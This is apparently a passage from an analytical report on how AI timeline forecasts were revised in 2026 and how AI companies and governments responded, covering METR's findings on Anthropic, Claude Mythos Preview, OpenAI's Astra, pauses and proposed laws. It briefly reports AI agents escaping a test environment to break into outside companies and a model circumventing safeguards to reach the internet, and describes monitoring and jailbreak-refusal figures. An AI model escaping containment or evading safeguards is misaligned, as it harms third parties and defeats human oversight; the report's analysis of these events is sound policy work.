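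More recently, many other forecasters made the same kind of error. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd also found that his own projections for the end of 2026, which he had described as continuing the trend, were too slow. But all these forecasts covered the same unusually fast period.

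The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a more general test in 2021. It uses two quantities:

movement = the sum of the squared changes in a probability

uncertainty = *p* × (1 − *p*)

If a forecaster revises correctly, her total movement should on average equal the fall in her uncertainty. Suppose she gives an event a 20% chance and then learns for certain whether it will happen. Her uncertainty falls from 0.16 to zero. One time in five she moves from 20% to 100%, a movement of 0.64, and otherwise she moves from 20% to zero, a movement of 0.04. Her average movement is therefore 0.16, equal to the fall in her uncertainty.

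Now suppose she goes from 20% to 50% and back, twice. Her movement is 0.36, but she is as uncertain as when she started. A single case like this could be bad luck, but if it happens on many questions, she is reacting to noise. If her movement is consistently smaller than the fall in uncertainty, she is reacting too little.

To apply this test to AI, a researcher would need repeated probability forecasts of the same event, with a fixed definition, for many questions whose outcomes are known. Published AGI forecasts rarely meet these conditions. Most give medians rather than probabilities, the milestones change, and the outcomes are still unknown.

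### Surveys and forecasting platforms

AI researchers changed their forecasts sharply after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed them in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. The median date for a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. That date had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

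The surveys asked very similar questions, so a change of definition does not explain these revisions. But the respondents were not all the same people, and there were almost four times as many in 2023. Much also happened between the surveys besides the release of ChatGPT, including the release of GPT-4. The timing makes new evidence the most likely cause, but it does not show which event mattered most.

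The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2031 at the end of 2024, then later again to about 2033 by early 2026. The passage of time accounts for some of that delay. The rest could reflect disappointment with progress in 2025, when Lifland's dates also began to move later.

These delays look badly timed in retrospect, because METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025 and some forecasters were still moving their predictions later after that. But they could not see Anthropic's internal results, and a delay may have been reasonable given the public evidence.

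The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel answers the same questions regularly, but its spring 2026 forecast of METR's 80% time horizon still fell behind AI progress.

### The AI Futures Project, from 2025 to August 2026

The AI Futures Project has explained its revisions in unusual detail. In a note added to the project's scenario *AI 2027* in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that 2027 had been their most likely single year for the arrival of AGI and that their medians were somewhat later, although the scenario is often taken as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. The median can be later than the most likely year because the possible dates extend much further after that year than before it.

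The table shows the project's main revisions since then. The Automated Coder milestone concerns programming, and the harder Superhuman AI Researcher milestone concerns all of AI research.

| Published | Forecast | Earlier median | New median | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full coding automation | Not one fixed date | Three to five years later | Changed model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder, Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | New results, new test version, lower requirement |
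| April 2026 | Automated Coder, Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | New results, new test version |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | New methods and updated estimates |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder, Lifland | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | New methods and updated estimates |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, Lifland | About 2030 | 2027 | METR's findings at Anthropic |

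The December revision came mostly from how the rebuilt model treats research automation, not from slow progress in 2025.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists several causes for the April revision. New models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They did so partly because METR had measured progress with a new set of tasks, which produced a faster trend than the old set did.

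After seeing how capable Opus 4.6 was, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one year. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings his forecast date for the Automated Coder forward by about six months.

Evidence other than benchmark results also supported an earlier date. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies also kept predicting that AI would automate research even sooner than the project expected. The forecasters gave these predictions a little weight, since they would have counted the opposite view as evidence for a later date.

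In August the project added its forecasts based on coding uplift and revenue. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said that their timelines had become only slightly shorter and that they were somewhat more confident because of the better methods. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. A preliminary update in July raised the estimate to about 75%, and the August post gave a range of 70% to 90%.

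The forecasters were still very uncertain. Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030. They said these dates assumed companies would go as fast as was technically feasible. A delay caused by a deliberate slowdown would therefore not show that they had misjudged the technology.

### The revision of November 2026

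On 10 November, five days after METR published its report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its predicted dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

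The forecasters inferred from METR's estimates that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Attributing 80% of the extra progress to AI gives roughly this figure, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 is 1.72. Even in Kokotajlo's August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The speed-up was also about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

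The forecasters used six methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend what staff report about how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift for each point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
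| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of software improving itself | 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

Davidson's model gives that date only if better software can sustain an acceleration without more hardware. Several of the other methods leave out any further speedup from automation, so their dates could be too late. Most of the six dates rely on Anthropic's measurements or its employees' opinions, so they are not independent, and an error in the estimated acceleration would affect several of them.

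The last method is close to the Bayesian calculation above. The AI Futures Model produces thousands of possible histories, and the forecasters kept those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In a typical example of the histories they kept, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher, and progress quickly accelerates. When the forecasters also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, the predicted dates became later.

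Filtering works well if the model is right and an unlikely history has occurred, but is less useful if the model is wrong. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure of a model that gives a result a 4% chance, and thinks the result has a 40% chance if the model is wrong. Once the result occurs, she should be about 53% sure that the model is wrong. She can then learn little from the surviving runs about what will happen next.

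Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in their model by considering different parameter values and changes to its structure, but reached no strong conclusion. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main findings. The November revision began with new data, but its exact dates depend on a model that had just failed to predict those data.

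### Whether the evidence was already available

The size of these revisions surprised the blogger Zvi, who had already moved his own forecasts a long way and made only minor changes after METR's report. In his view, Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and six weeks earlier the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Zvi thought people were probably right to make large revisions now, but that if they needed to, they had been wrong before.

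Much of the evidence was already public. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated the overall acceleration at 1.7, compared with METR's later estimate of 1.9. If AI was responsible for 80% of the extra progress, the AI speed-up was 1.56 by Anthropic's estimate and 1.72 by METR's. A forecaster who had fully believed Anthropic would already have made most of the adjustment.

But she had reasons to be more cautious, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and outsiders could not check its data. METR provided an independent assessment, results from newer models and its own estimate of AI's contribution. Each justified some further revision, even if the headline number barely changed.

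The acceleration probably began to matter well before forecasters reacted to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by 15 July. The AI Futures Project published its August forecasts a month later. Its forecasters may have missed some public clues, but some of the information they lacked was confidential.

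Zvi also worried that some people were now going too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. This difference can be smaller than it sounds. For example, a forecaster at 45% would move to 60% after seeing evidence about 1.8 times as likely if the milestone arrives in 2027 as if it doesn't.

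### What AI does at work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) objected to the charts behind many of the short timelines. Naam compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with new data on how AI performs in daily work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the systems could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates were about six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

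Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the AI's tools. He also notes that METR's times are for skilled programmers in general, and that an expert in the relevant subject can sometimes finish up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap would shrink to three- or fourfold.

That is close to the gap in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which puts the difference between METR's tasks and randomly selected work inside AI companies at a factor of two or three. The two comparisons use different methods, so the match could be a coincidence. The Redwood post also describes a much larger gap in the other direction, on big software tasks whose results are easy to check, where the 50% horizon seemed to be about twenty times as long as on METR's tasks. The writer had expected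 a factor of four, and being so far off was one reason they revised their predictions towards faster progress.

An AI system can therefore have very different time horizons on different kinds of work. A forecaster who knows only its horizon on METR's tasks may greatly underestimate its horizon on a precisely specified programming project and greatly overestimate it on an ordinary day's research.

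A constant gap would delay a milestone without stopping progress. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap would delay it by about twenty months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. If that continues, faster gains on benchmarks may not bring full automation of research much closer.

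Five months is a short period for measuring a trend. The tasks may also have changed, since people tend to give a more capable assistant harder assignments. That would hold down the success rate even as the AI improved. Still, Naam's data are closer than a benchmark to the work a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do.

Naam's criticism affects some revisions more than others. In April the AI Futures Project relied heavily on METR's time horizon, so a large gap between that measure and real work would weaken its reasons for moving its forecast earlier. The November revision depended mainly on how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Naam's evidence casts doubt on how quickly an acceleration in benchmark scores will lead to AI that can do research alone, but it does not contradict Anthropic's acceleration, because it comes from other companies and measures something else.

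Naam also questions what caused the acceleration. He notes that some of Anthropic's public progress came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed.

### How much weight a redacted report can bear

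Naam called Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expected AI to double its pace of progress soon, and urged developers to compete on how much they disclosed. Others accepted the redactions as a necessary tradeoff for giving METR access. Forecasters still have to decide how far to trust a conclusion without seeing most of the reasons for it.

She should still give the conclusion some weight, because METR's staff saw far more than she did and had not expected a large acceleration. But she should avoid counting the same evidence repeatedly. Anthropic's system cards, METR's report and the forecasts that cite it all draw partly on Anthropic's scores for its own models. If she revises her forecast separately after reading each of them, she will move it too far.

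The 1.7 estimate is especially sensitive to the missing evidence because it combines a measured acceleration with a guess about its cause. If AI was responsible for 40% of the extra progress instead of 80%, its contribution falls from 1.72 to 1.36. If the acceleration was only 1.4, as METR found when it included other developers' models, an 80% share gives 1.32. Both results are close to the top of the range Greenblatt had expected and would have required a much smaller revision.

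Karthik Tadepalli wrote a largely favourable explanation of METR's findings but changed his mind within three weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. Using a model of Greenblatt's, he calculates that twice the usual experimental compute would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 even if AI helped no more than before. He thinks such an increase in compute is very likely, because a company whose researchers have become more productive would want them to run more experiments.

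This would reduce the share of the acceleration that comes directly from AI's help. But if Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still an indirect cause of the resulting progress.

Tadepalli also doubts the productivity gains that Anthropic's employees reported. In his first article, he showed that a sevenfold speed-up in researchers' work could explain a 1.6-fold speed-up in overall progress. He later worked out that, if that explanation were right, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to losing its best AI models. He suspects that few of its researchers would agree.

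OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli infers that AI makes their work only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%. The comparison probably understates AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 is already a useful assistant. It also concerns a different company. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be only slightly larger.

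His alternative causes, even combined, may not account for METR's central estimate of 1.9, because a factor of 1.24 from experimental compute and 1.12 from AI's help multiply to only about 1.4. His argument fits better with METR's lower estimates, or with a larger contribution from AI than the OpenAI survey implies.

Google's recent progress is another reason for his doubts. Its new Gemini models had caught up with competitors' public models, although its own figures on research automation looked closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. If AI assistance had become the main source of progress, he would not have expected a company with weaker internal models to catch up. He accepts that Google's unreleased models may still be behind.

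His remaining objection is to how the milestone is defined. METR studied whether AI was speeding up AI research, and an AI that takes over that research might not necessarily become better than human experts at everything else soon afterward. It might lack data from other fields, or struggle with work that has no clear measure of success. The AI Futures Project assumes that better AI research will solve these problems fairly soon. METR's report gives someone who already doubted this little reason to change her mind, even if she now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher much earlier.

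People could begin to score the November forecasts at the end of 2027. But the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and Lifland and colleagues published them together with a call to slow it. If companies or governments slow it substantially, the absence of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2028 will not show whether the forecasters revised too far.

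## How developers and governments reacted

Forecasters can respond to a capability jump by changing a prediction in an afternoon, but developers and governments have to hold back a product, stop work or write rules, which takes longer and costs more. In 2026 their reactions usually involved four steps: someone detected an unusual result, further tests or outside experts confirmed it, managers or officials decided what to do, and a measure took effect. The steps did not always come in this order, because a company can act on a result before confirming it.

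Some reactions followed a measured capability, and others followed a forecast of what later models could do. Several pauses followed security incidents in which AI agents entered computer systems without permission. Such an incident can happen because a model is unexpectedly capable or because a company has secured its test environment badly, so a pause after one is weak evidence that the company had recognised a jump in capability.

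### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to release to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company had spent a few weeks using the model to search important software for security flaws, and that it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

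Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon, so it tried to give defenders a head start on repairing such flaws before attackers could exploit them. It gave access to the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It also published a 244-page system card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was Anthropic's first system card for a model it was not offering commercially.

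A developer may benefit from describing its product as dangerously powerful, so independent tests were important. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which the model carried out a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

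The gap looks smaller when measured by partial progress. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, about 38% more than the 16 completed by the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The rate of complete takeovers, by contrast, rose from zero to three in ten. This is a threshold effect, because a model that gets stuck on one step cannot finish the attack.

AISI's simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the test may have understated the model's ability, because the model was still improving at the largest computing budget AISI allowed.

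In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. The rise from three successes to six on the 32-step attack is weak evidence of improvement, because a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. The first success on the second simulation is a clearer sign of improvement.

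The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that AISI had also shortened its estimate of the doubling time for AI's cyber capabilities, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February. By May, both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even the faster trend. It was unclear whether this was a one-off jump or a lasting change of pace. GPT-5.5's results suggest that the defenders' head start was short, since a second company had a model well above the trend within about five weeks of Anthropic's announcement.

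AISI gave organisations mostly familiar advice, which was to install security updates, control who has access to their systems, configure those systems securely and keep thorough logs. It also began planning simulations with active defenders, because undefended networks would soon be too easy a test to tell the best models apart. In the United States, Anthropic was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with officials. Both governments could begin this work without new laws.

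Anthropic restricted Mythos before outsiders had publicly confirmed what it could do. By 7 April, many partners had been using it for several weeks, but AISI had not yet published its results. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei estimated in October that holding the model back had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic expanded access for security professionals on 6 October, six months after the announcement, through a programme with three levels.

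Anthropic responded to a measured capability after watching the model find and exploit real flaws. The plan to equip defenders first also depended on a forecast that other developers would soon catch up.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used a forecast to prepare for the "High" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* explains that the company expected its models to keep improving, so it was planning as though each new one could reach that level. It first treated a model as High in February 2026. For the next level, Critical, it reacted to test results instead.

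A model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical level. Tests over the previous few days had shown large advances, and the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

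Confirmation came 25 days later, on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. On that test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

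By acting on 7 August, before it had confirmation, OpenAI risked delaying some work for 25 days unnecessarily. But if it had waited, its staff would have spent those 25 days developing a Critical model under weaker controls. That could have been a much more serious mistake, so "cannot rule out" was a sensible standard for temporary measures.

The tests were only one reason OpenAI slowed down that summer. In July, some of its agents escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into outside companies' systems. Astra had no part in this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company immediately stopped its leading models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems. It then restored these activities one at a time as it made them safer.

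OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it cited both the incident and Astra's results as reasons for slowing down, but its *Path to Astra* describes the two-week pause as following the incident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the same explanation in July, before the company announced anything about Astra's tests. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

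OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, then extend them to more defenders. The rollout began on 3 September, according to AFP. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had other safeguards to catch some of the attempts the model didn't refuse.

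Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public entirely, while OpenAI withheld only some of Astra's capabilities. OpenAI's approach lets people benefit from a model's other abilities sooner, but it depends on the safeguards working every day with a huge number of users. OpenAI also estimated that its monitors needed roughly 20% as much computation as the activity they were checking. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards could mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

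### Calls to slow the industry

Some AI researchers wanted more than restrictions on individual models. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its incident, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, including Amodei, on the day the letter was published.

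The signatories wanted the tools for a slowdown to exist in case one ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

The letter, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, based its appeal on a forecast by the leading companies that they could be close to automating AI research. The recent incident may have persuaded some people to sign, but an appeal with more than a thousand signatures probably took longer than a week to organise. Altman made the connection more directly when he told a podcast that companies might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden around" new capabilities.

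A company that slows down alone risks falling behind, even if every company would prefer that all of them slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei urged the whole industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as ETV Bharat quotes him. He was mainly concerned about where the trend was heading, since AI was becoming better at building the next generation of AI.

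The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese-language analysis from UA.News, reports that Altman agreed almost immediately and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported the idea.

Endorsing a slower pace was easy for the companies until one of them had to give something up. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned a few days later that the agreement would be harder to put into practice. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and two more models on 9 November. A company can sell a finished model and still train the next one more slowly. But Tech Trenches sees a pattern in which companies release products that earn money on schedule and delay only the work that outsiders cannot see.

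OpenAI did delay training its most powerful models in September, but Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes this to an internal model that had circumvented safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI was again reacting to an incident, only weeks after tightening its controls in response to the first.

### Government agreements and legislation

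The US government responded to the September debate with agreements rather than new limits. Reuters reported that the United States and China agreed to begin a dialogue on advanced AI after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The US announcement on 25 September included a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which could reduce the danger of misunderstandings in an emergency but does not slow AI development.

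Four days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House, according to the Associated Press. The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. It has no legal force, and a company could follow all of it while training models as fast as before. Both agreements followed a summer of incidents and came roughly two weeks after Amodei's essay, so it is hard to attribute them to any one trigger.

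Legislation was slower, partly for political reasons. *AI Tech Brief*, a newsletter, reports that many senior Democrats privately saw no advantage in proposing a law on the most advanced AI before the next Congress begins in January 2027, when they expected to control the House of Representatives. Waiting might strengthen their negotiating position, but it also meant that serious work on a bill would start more than five months after the employees' letter.

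In the meantime, most AI regulation came from the states. Mother Jones reports that requirements for independent audits are slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress.

### After METR's November report

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed alarmed many people who study extreme risks from AI, including Paul Christiano, who was by then on OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself, he saw a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls the view that an overthrow could come that soon an outlier, even among people who worry about such risks.

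On 30 November, 25 days after METR published its report, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge collection of data. The report's publication cannot have caused the delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in its October prospectus, ten days before the report came out. Anthropic may still have been reacting to the same evidence, since it had supplied METR's data.

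The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that no incident had prompted it. He wanted to better protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. If this account is complete, Anthropic paused because of risks it expected from a model that did not yet exist, which makes this the clearest example in 2026 of a pause triggered by a forecast.

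The pause was only partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued and would recover some of the lost time. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than a hundred other employees. Amodei also promised to extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, but outsiders still have no way to check the dates.

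Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using it for research to make future models more capable. The company could use the model immediately for safety and security work. Amodei wanted a law requiring every leading developer to wait longer, about 60 to 90 days.

Researchers can keep using the old model while they wait, so the amount of work lost depends on how much better the new one is. If the new model makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait sets them back by about 2.3 days of work with the new model, and a 90-day wait by 15. If it makes research twice as fast, the losses rise to 7 and 45 days. The rule would therefore slow a company most after a large jump, when regulators would most need extra time. Its weakness is that the company decides which research counts as safety work.

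The waiting period was part of a wider proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on choices by developers and governments. His suggested law would let regulators block dangerous releases. It would also limit how fast the most powerful models advance, which it could do by capping the computation used to improve AI or by requiring particular safeguards before a company trains or deploys a model above a given level of ability. According to UA.News, he preferred requiring safeguards but left the regulator to choose the levels.

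Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different proposal the same day. They wanted to limit how far AI could surpass human intelligence and let developers raise the limit as their safety methods improved. OpenAI suggested tracking a model's general ability with perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that developers calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. OpenAI did not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

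### Speed, reversibility and cost

The table compares the main reactions. The entry for a federal law is a projection, since Congress had not passed one.

| Reaction | Trigger | Speed | How it could end | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access to Mythos Preview | Measured capability | Partners had access weeks before the announcement | Anthropic could widen access at any time | Part of Anthropic's lead |
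| OpenAI's halt to tool use in research | Incident | Immediate | Each activity resumed once it was safer | Delayed research |
| Stricter controls on Astra | Early test results | Within a day of OpenAI's conclusion | Work resumed once it met the new rules | About 20% more computation for monitored work |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Expected risks of the next model | Before pretraining began | Anthropic decides | At least six weeks |
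| White House accord | Unclear | About two weeks after Amodei's essay | Companies can stop complying | Small so far |
| Federal law on pace | Forecasts and incidents | Not before 2027 | Congress would have to change it | Depends on the limits |

Companies that restricted their own models reacted fastest, because they needed nobody else's agreement and had usually seen the evidence first. Governments had to persuade companies, other countries or their own legislators, often with much less information.

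It is also much easier to relax a restriction than to undo a release, which is a good reason to start with a limited release when the evidence is uncertain. Anthropic could widen access to Mythos Preview whenever it chose. If it had released the model to everyone in April, it could have withdrawn it later, but attackers would still have known about any flaws they had already found.

A measure that a company can easily reverse may not last under intense competition. Anthropic, for example, can end its pretraining delay without anyone else's permission. A law would be harder to abandon and therefore more reliable, but any mistakes in its limits would do more damage.

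### The case that the reactions were too slow

Critics can point out that AI is advancing faster than governments act. If AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, they would have more than doubled between the employees' letter and the start of the next Congress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but very slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

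The companies acted faster, but often only after something had gone wrong. OpenAI hardened its research systems and extended its monitoring after its agents had broken into other companies. OpenAI said it had previously focused monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest and had not covered all training and other work in which models used tools. Applying its August standards in June might have prevented the July incident or at least stopped it sooner.

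Zvi thought people should have reacted to faster AI research before METR's report. He quotes Ajeya Cotra's judgement that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" in research. If she is right, Anthropic had reached a point it had said in advance would require more caution, and outsiders had not yet agreed that research had accelerated.

Zvi also thinks that the companies' measures are too weak. In his response to Amodei's second essay, he calls even the high standards that Anthropic hopes its rivals will copy "woefully inadequate". From this point of view, a six-week delay is a useful precedent but far too short if AI may soon be able to build its own successors.

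### The case against slowing down

Trump was sceptical of the calls for a slowdown and promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The main argument on his side is competition with China, which some Democrats also cite. Josh Gottheimer, a moderate Democratic congressman quoted in *AI Tech Brief*, has said that the country must keep building the infrastructure that allows it to lead. Anthropic itself argued in April that the United States and its allies needed to keep a decisive lead because of AI's cyber capabilities.

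Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay across the whole American industry would use up 12% to 23% of that lead. Anthropic's delay should reduce the lead by less, because its American competitors can keep training. A long national slowdown would be much riskier unless China also agreed to one, which is why the signatories of the July letter asked for an international effort.

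Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. UA.News notes that Nvidia profits from building AI infrastructure and would probably receive fewer orders if developers trained fewer models. But Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news outlet Semafor, argues that a slower pace could also help AI companies financially, because each more capable model costs far more to build. If they spent less on the race, investors could more easily see how they would make a profit.

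Other critics suspect Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused it in 2025 of using fear to do this. Amodei says the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he has not defined that threshold, so smaller developers cannot tell whether they would have to comply. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation, arguing that regulatory capture usually develops in private over years, while the debate about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry.

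Courts might also treat competitors as a cartel if they agree among themselves to slow down. OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid this problem, so the objection applies more to private agreements than to slowing down itself.

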